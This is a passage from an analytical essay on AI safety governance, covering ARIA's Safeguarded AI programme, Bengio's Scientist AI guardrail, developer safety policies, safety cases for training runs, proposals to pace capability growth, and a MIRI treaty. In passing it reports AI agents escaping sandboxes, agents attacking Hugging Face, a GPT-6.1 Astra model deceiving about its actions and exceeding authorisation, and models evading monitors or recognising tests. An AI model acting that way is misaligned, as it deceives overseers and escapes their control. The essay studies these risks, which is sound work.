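Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is a reasonable reply to critics who might say that the world is too complicated for the method. But it does not show that people will have a model they can understand before a dangerous AI has one of its own.

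AI could help build the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn to predict its surroundings while building a simplified symbolic model of them that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error this simplification introduces. The proposal is still a research agenda, and its separate pieces do not yet together provide a guarantee for a general agent.

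### How the UK programme changed

Dalrymple led the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced a plan to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would assess the risks posed by other AI agents and keep those agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

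AI then advanced faster than the programme had planned for. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, but now expected general models to gain many of the same abilities. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme shortly before applications closed.

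In January 2026, Dalrymple warned more broadly that the science needed to guarantee safe behaviour might not arrive in time, given the economic pressure to release powerful systems. The Tribune's *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years*, which draws on a report in The Guardian, covers this warning and also his view that limits, safeguards and monitoring might be the only realistic option in the short term. He has spent years developing the mathematical approach, so his doubts about its timing are worth taking seriously.

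Dalrymple is now the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs it. In her *Safeguarded AI* thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann moves £18 million from specialised AI to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

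This goal is much more modest than guaranteeing the behaviour of a general AI, but it addresses a real weakness. OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped through flaws in ordinary software, and it is easier to specify how software should behave than to specify what counts as harm. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter built to carry a crew.

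Such proofs used to take too much work to write for large systems. AI could change that by finding the proofs, which is the hard part. A small, trusted program can then easily check them, even if the AI that wrote them is untrustworthy. This avoids much of the difficulty of automated alignment research, where mistakes may go unnoticed. People still have to check that the AI has proved the right statement, and Ammann expects this to become human reviewers' main task.

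### AI without goals of its own

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who also co-authored the paper on guaranteed safe AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

The design separates prediction from action. One part generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how likely each is. The other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than evidence that it is true. This should make the system less likely to imitate people's goals and deceptions.

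A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent took an action *a*, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over its theories:

*P*(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ *P*(harm | *a*, *T*) × *P*(*T* | *D*).

Here *D* is the data, *T* is a theory, and the sum covers all the theories. Suppose one theory has a probability of 98% and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a probability of 2% and implies a 50% chance. The overall chance of harm is about 1.1%. A guardrail that blocked anything above 1% would stop the action, but an AI that relied only on the more likely theory would allow it.

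The calculation needs reasonable probabilities for the theories, and these are hard to obtain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine learning methods can be confidently wrong in new situations, and that exact calculation over all possible theories usually takes too much computing power. They discuss an approximation developed by Bengio and others, in which a neural network learns to sample theories according to their probability. The approximation should improve with more training, but averaging over the sampled theories will not reveal a danger that none of them predicts.

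It is also doubtful that people would leave such a system without goals. Anyone could make the predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection to tool-like AI in general. He expects competition to push people to give AI systems goals and remove humans who no longer contribute to the work.

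Even an honest prediction can influence events. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, may cause its customers to withdraw their money. The system might learn to favour self-fulfilling forecasts if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true. Designers would have to prevent this, for example by training it on events that its answers could not have affected.

These objections weaken the claim that the design would make AI safe by itself. They matter less when the Scientist AI is used as a guardrail, because the agent already exists and the Scientist AI only has to judge the agent's actions. The guardrail could help if it fails in different ways from the agent, but it still needs a definition of harm and must recognise plans more sophisticated than any in its data.

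### Thresholds fixed in advance

Developers' policies specify dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model with those abilities must have, without requiring a theory of AI or a new design. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies include conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards are inadequate. Developers typically commit to testing for the abilities during training and both before and after deployment.

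Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary, a level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for biological weapons that are too unreliable to be useful in practice. A level 3 model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously to a limited extent. Anthropic initially described level 4 and above in much less detail, and planned to define them as models improved.

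In May 2025, Anthropic applied the level 3 protections in its safety policy to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was a cautious use of the policy, but in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a *High* capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a *Critical* capability as one that could open new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can do either of the following without human help, beyond being given a broad goal:

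- find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out the Critical level | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools |
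| 1 September | Critical level reached | Required stronger safeguards during development and before release |
| 3 September | Critical level reached | Released Astra broadly with stronger protections against cyber misuse |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the stricter rules included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's parameters. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's strongest cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could block legitimate work as suspected misuse, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

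The threshold worked as OpenAI intended. It led OpenAI to act 25 days before the company was sure that Astra was Critical, and to accept delays and inconvenience for customers. But the pause also implies that some work on Astra had not met the standard for developing a Critical model. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, so the model may cross the threshold before the safeguards are in place.

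The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had not designated any model Critical, so the framework required safeguards only before deployment, and the attacking agents were still being tested. The framework also tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including that they can be measured. Long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards were both important in the attack, but in 2025 OpenAI had listed them as subjects for further research, without the commitments that came with its tracked categories.

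OpenAI is now extending its Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that many of the framework's thresholds date from 2023 and that models are now approaching or crossing them. Revising the rules is sensible when they have missed something. Relaxing a rule just as it began to cost the company money would be more worrying, and a policy the company can rewrite alone offers little protection against that.

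### Making the case before training

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases place the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why they think a system does not pose an unacceptable risk. The developer has to show that the system passes its tests and also explain why those tests would reveal the danger.

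On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The proposal covers training, when the agents in the July attack were already dangerous. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that it does not cover later use of the model.

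OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to address three layers of protection:

- *Alignment*: clean the training data, stop rewarding agents that cheat, and halt the run if warning signs such as evaluation awareness pass a set limit.
- *Containment*: use saved versions of the model to attack its own sandbox, and test every service it can reach.
- *Monitoring*: catch as many harmful actions as possible, alert staff and pause the run automatically if nobody responds.

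The guidelines also call for records that agents cannot alter, a way to find everything that a misaligned model helped produce, and a written account of the remaining risk. Staff would record their dissent by imagining that the run had gone wrong and explaining why.

A good safety case would need evidence about how the layers of protection fail together as well as how well each works alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tries to attack an outside system during training, a 10% chance that it can get out if it tries, and a 10% chance that monitors then miss it. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected attack is 0.1%. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at avoiding monitors. If monitors miss half of the models that escape, the chance rises to 0.5%.

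OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities emerge as models grow. An aircraft engineer can explain why a wing will bear a load, but an AI developer may have to rely on tests that the model can recognise as tests. Without better theory, a safety case can only organise the evidence and show what is missing.

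### Who decides whether the case is good enough

Under the guidelines, several senior people would review each case, and any one of them could stop the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it may also discourage them from recording incidents.

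All of these people work for the company that wants to train the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff too, so that one level of management does not hold all the power. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted attack as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This would be useful, because blocked attempts show what a model would do if the safeguard failed. He thinks the guidelines are a large improvement but would not be a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

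By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Board oversight partly answers Mowshowitz's objection, but regulators and other outside bodies still have no veto.

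There is some evidence that OpenAI will reject a model on safety grounds. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. But OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called this a normal business decision about a model that would not have been good for users. OpenAI would face a harder test if a model pleased customers but failed its safety review.

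David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, argues that rules are not enough without a change of culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that determined people can get around any set of rules. A safety case is especially easy to get around because the same company chooses the evidence, writes the argument and judges the result.

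### Acting before the evidence is in

All these approaches face what the first International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., January 2025) calls the *evidence dilemma*. If governments act before there is strong evidence of a risk, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait, a sudden advance in AI may leave too little time to prepare. Developers face the same choice.

Whether to build a safeguard now or wait for evidence of the danger depends partly on whether that evidence will arrive in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that it would then do $100 billion of damage. A safeguard built now would cost $2 billion and prevent only half the damage, because its builders would not know exactly what they were guarding against. If they waited for evidence, a better safeguard could prevent 90%, and they would pay for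 it only if the danger were real.

Acting now has an expected benefit of $3 billion after costs. Waiting has an expected benefit of $8.8 billion multiplied by the chance that a real danger gives enough warning. Waiting is therefore better if that chance is above about 34%. If the possible damage were $1 trillion and the costs stayed the same, the chance would have to be above 53%.

Faster capability growth strengthens the case for acting early because it leaves less time between a warning and a disaster. But some faults are very hard to imagine before they appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need limited releases, monitoring and the ability to reverse a decision. ARIA had a similar problem at a larger scale. It planned its programme for a future in which dangerous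 AI might stay out of public hands, but within two years it considered that assumption false.

Thresholds are an attempt to escape the dilemma by agreeing on a response early and carrying it out only when evidence appears. People still have to decide how much evidence is enough. With Astra, OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting to confirm it.

A dispute over GPT-2 concerns the same burden of proof. In February 2019, OpenAI announced this language model but withheld the full version, fearing misuse such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety cited this approach as its example of caution that made sense only if AGI would arrive in a sudden leap.

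Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, publicly objected. He said nobody had based the decision on a sudden leap, and that releasing the model in stages and sharing the lessons was an early form of the iterative deployment OpenAI now favours. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but said this was clear only afterwards, and asked what evidence had shown in advance that the caution was excessive. He warned that OpenAI seemed to be asking for overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down.

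Brundage is right that a harmless outcome does not show that a precaution was a mistake. The delay did little harm and was easy to reverse. OpenAI has a fair point that delaying every model this way would withhold useful tools and teach developers less about how people use them. A nine-month delay would be far more harmful today because capability doubles every four months, so a model would be more than two doublings behind the newest ones by the time everyone could use it.

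## Slowing capability growth so that safety work can catch up

Capability doubles every few months because developers keep spending money, computing power and research time on it. They could slow down, which would give safety teams more time to work on each generation of models. Supporters call this *pacing* and distinguish it from a pause, in which development stops. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, a commentator on AI safety, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

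### What a longer doubling time buys

The table shows how much capability grows during a repair cycle of *τ* months, 2^(*τ*/*T*), as the doubling time *T* gets longer.

| Repair cycle | Doubling every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |

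Doubling the capability doubling time *T* has the same effect on growth per cycle as halving the repair cycle *τ*. With a six-month cycle, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight cuts capability growth per cycle from a factor of 2.8 to 1.7, the same reduction as shortening the cycle to three months. This helps, but the next model is still considerably stronger than the one that was repaired. Keeping growth below 10% per six-month cycle would require a doubling time of about 44 months, 11 times the current one.

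Slower growth could also shrink the backlog of unrepaired faults. Suppose that each doubling of capability brings 48 new faults and that a team repairs 10 a month. If capability doubles every four months, 12 faults arrive each month and the backlog grows by two a month. If it doubles every eight months, six arrive each month and the backlog shrinks by four a month. The benefit would be smaller if most faults came from wider use of AI rather than from new abilities.

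Extra time helps only if people use it to do the missing safety work, and some of that work may be impossible until stronger models exist. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is three doublings away and making it safe takes 18 months of work. At four months per doubling, developers have only 12 months. At eight months per doubling they have 24, which is enough if none of the work has to wait for stronger models. But if 12 of the 18 months of work require models from the last doubling, developers have only eight months for that part and still fail. They would do better to save most of the delay for the last doubling.

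Amodei thinks researchers can already learn enough from today's models that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability would greatly reduce the risk. At the current rate, capability would double three to six times in that period.

Pachocki says OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. For instance, researchers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until they had built models that reasoned in writing. If future safety methods also depend on new capabilities, a slowdown will delay them too. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of safety work that needs no new discovery, since several of the 2026 escapes came from badly secured software and unread alerts.

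### Proposals from inside the laboratories

In the summer of 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune that the signatories included many of its employees and some of its senior leaders, and that they wanted greater coordination on pacing. Eth thinks almost all of the signatories want better chatbots, medicine and science, but do not want superintelligence in 2027. Another commentator quoted by Mowshowitz sympathises with this aim but has no idea how anyone would measure a speed limit for AI development.

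Employees and executives appealed for coordination because they doubted that one company could slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes them as having to either slow down and fall behind or press ahead and risk a loss of control. In his September essay, for example, Pachocki writes that OpenAI is directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right collective choice. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers agree on shared safety bars, which are conditions a developer must meet before continuing. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could then enforce them.

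Amodei's September essay divides the problem into three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises how Amodei would use the time. Companies would strengthen their monitoring and sandboxes, do more alignment research, learn more about what happens inside models, and improve their tests. He also favours checkpoints. When a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before releasing it or training it further.

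The second step runs into competition law, which generally stops rival companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, also identified antitrust law as a major obstacle. It described four schemes under which developers would pause when dangerous capabilities were discovered: a voluntary one that relied on public pressure, a collective agreement, a shared auditor for several companies, and a legal duty. Amodei wants governments to host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

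### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can take Amodei's first step, embedding evaluators, without an agreement. Embedded evaluators let people outside a company check its promise to slow down, which would otherwise be worth little, though they do not slow development themselves. Bank regulators already do something similar when they sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

By mid-October 2026, six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what the company removed. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval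 to publish.

This is much better than a visit of a few days, but evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The worries about Astra's new architecture suggest that the last restriction could matter for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and both had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies are doing something good but have not fully kept the promise of employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

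An evaluator who finds a serious problem can report it but cannot stop a training run. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Embedded evaluators could help verify the pace, but someone would still have to set it.

### A speed limit on recursive self-improvement

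In his second essay, on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed American legislation to set the pace of capability growth. It is built on five principles, three of which cover risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would assess risks when they began training a new frontier model, began using it internally or released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

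The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable, which would give people time to study it first. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

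Anthropic has begun with its own experiment, a 14-day wait before its strongest model can work on capability. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical commentary on the essay, notes that safety research is exempt. The exemption makes the idea more attractive than a general delay, because it gives safety research a small head start each time. The boundary may be hard to enforce, because work on a training method can serve both safety and capability.

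*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how quickly AI could take over AI research. The estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

| Waiting period, applied throughout | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
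|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The delays are short because developers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The estimate for the longer period also generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland calls the proposal promising but wants a longer wait.

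Häggström (2026) is far less patient in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a suggestion of slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Under Lifland's model, the actual delay may be even shorter, because research continues during each wait.

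The criticism is fair if the 14-day rule is supposed to make AI safe. Amodei calls it a first small step, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique. But practising for a longer wait is useful only if that wait follows, and all of these periods are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

### Safety thresholds or limits on computing power

Amodei's fifth principle would let the government block training or release when a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. In theory, this is the most direct way to make safety keep pace with capability, because how fast a developer could move would depend on how fast its safeguards improved.

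Lifland and his colleagues prefer to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. Two of them, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes their warning that case-by-case regulation could give companies "a stamp of approval" for continuing dangerous work. Mowshowitz has a related worry that a company could satisfy the risk assessments on paper without changing anything important.

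Amodei reasonably objects that companies could get around compute limits more easily than tests of behaviour. Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of chips, so a fixed limit on computing power slows growth but does not set its rate. A limit also treats a careful developer and a careless one alike. However, an inspector can count chips without settling whether a model is aligned, which is a considerable advantage now that models' behaviour in tests and their written reasoning have become less reliable evidence. The two methods could work together, with a compute limit as the default and thresholds determining when to relax it.

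### A treaty, and the ability to stop

Researchers at MIRI want to stop the race to superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that keeps current AI applications but ends work toward superintelligence.

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s (powerful Nvidia chips) or the equivalent would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the training limit, even at full efficiency. A group with a small hidden cluster therefore could not break the ban quickly. Because better algorithms would gradually make the limit less effective, the treaty would also forbid research that advances toward superintelligence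 or makes cheating harder to detect.

The researchers accept that their plan has serious drawbacks. People would give up beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would lose money. The agreement could also create openings for authoritarian power, though the researchers think the present course creates more. They still support the plan because they consider a race to superintelligence even more dangerous.

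Scientific American reports that Anthropic had suggested a milder version of the idea in June 2026, a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI that was loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mechanism would need the participation of the leading laboratories and a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down.

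The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for building the ability to stop AI development. People who disagree about whether to stop now could still agree on this, because registering chips and arranging inspections may take years, while the evidence for stopping could arrive suddenly. Amodei, for example, opposes a pause but promises that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be made safe. Without an agreement in place, other companies could carry on if Anthropic stopped. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei has not explained how he would find out that he was wrong.

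The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone will learn to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, even with help from AI, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a long slowdown, possibly on the terms MIRI proposes. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing.

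### Competition with China and the cost of waiting

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China could catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that President Donald Trump has used this danger to argue for lighter rules. Amodei shares part of this concern. He rejects a pause partly because, he says, democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

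If the United States slowed down alone, it could delay its progress by at most the length of its lead before China caught up. According to Freedom Bunker's account of Amodei's November essay, he thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. For example, if the United States is nine months ahead and halves its speed while China continues as before, China catches up after 18 months. By then, the United States is nine months behind where it would otherwise have been. So even if it gave up its whole lead, the United States would gain at most about a year, which is the lower end of Amodei's hope and far short of the many years Lifland wants.

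Amodei proposes to extend the lead by slowing China as well. He would block shipments of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, and protect model weights and research secrets from theft. He also wants stricter measures against *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too. Mowshowitz suspects that such copying makes the American lead larger than it looks, because catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. But export controls may make China less willing to sign the kind of agreement that a long slowdown requires.

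A delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to roughly 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, it would have to lower that chance by 0.75 points.

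People who think extinction is a serious possibility will accept a long delay if it makes people safer. Opponents can argue that it would not, because if only careful developers slow down, the delay will cause deaths and may also increase the risk of extinction.

Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents and invent new protections. He warns that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness. Unlike a ban on training stronger models, a rule that limits only their use in capability research, such as Amodei's waiting period, would still allow people to use them to find and repair software flaws.

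Others distrust the people who would enforce the rules. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objects that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replies in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects more pointedly that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off, and that only large companies could afford the lawyers needed to comply. These are good reasons to give regulators narrow powers and clear procedures, but weaker reasons to leave the decisions to the companies. Amodei does ask for a defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

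### How voluntary restraint has fared

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026, shortly before the year's serious incidents made the pledge relevant. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, because a company that stops alone may only let a less careful competitor take the lead. But leading laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception could apply most of the time.

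Developers still slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents' attacks and escapes, and Anthropic slowed down in the autumn, although no new incident had forced it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, delayed full internal use of another model and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei says the training delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

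Anthropic clearly used the time, although the number of repairs is weak evidence of how serious the problems were. The effect on capability was probably small. In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If a company otherwise grew at 1.9 times the old rate, as METR found at Anthropic, it could stop all its work for six weeks and still be back on its old trend about 13 weeks after the stop began.

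Not all competitors slowed down with it. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google manager spoke in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also has its own commercial pressures, having gone public in November. Investors can punish a delay within a day, but its benefits may go unnoticed if it prevents a disaster.

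The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- controls inside each company, including measures to stop models from hacking systems they should not touch
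- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or standard testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. The accord could improve the repair cycle by making more people responsible for noticing faults, but it does not limit how fast capability grows. Amodei welcomed it but argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because one company that breaks its word can endanger the public.

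Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei's proposal is still an outline. Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, agrees with much of it but says Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying. He says the only federal bill it has promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. To test this, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

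Governments have also begun by cooperating on AI incidents rather than on slowing development. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could help each country learn sooner of failures in the other, and its operators would gain some practice in exchanging sensitive information. By early December, neither government had agreed to limit training or to let the other inspect its data centres.
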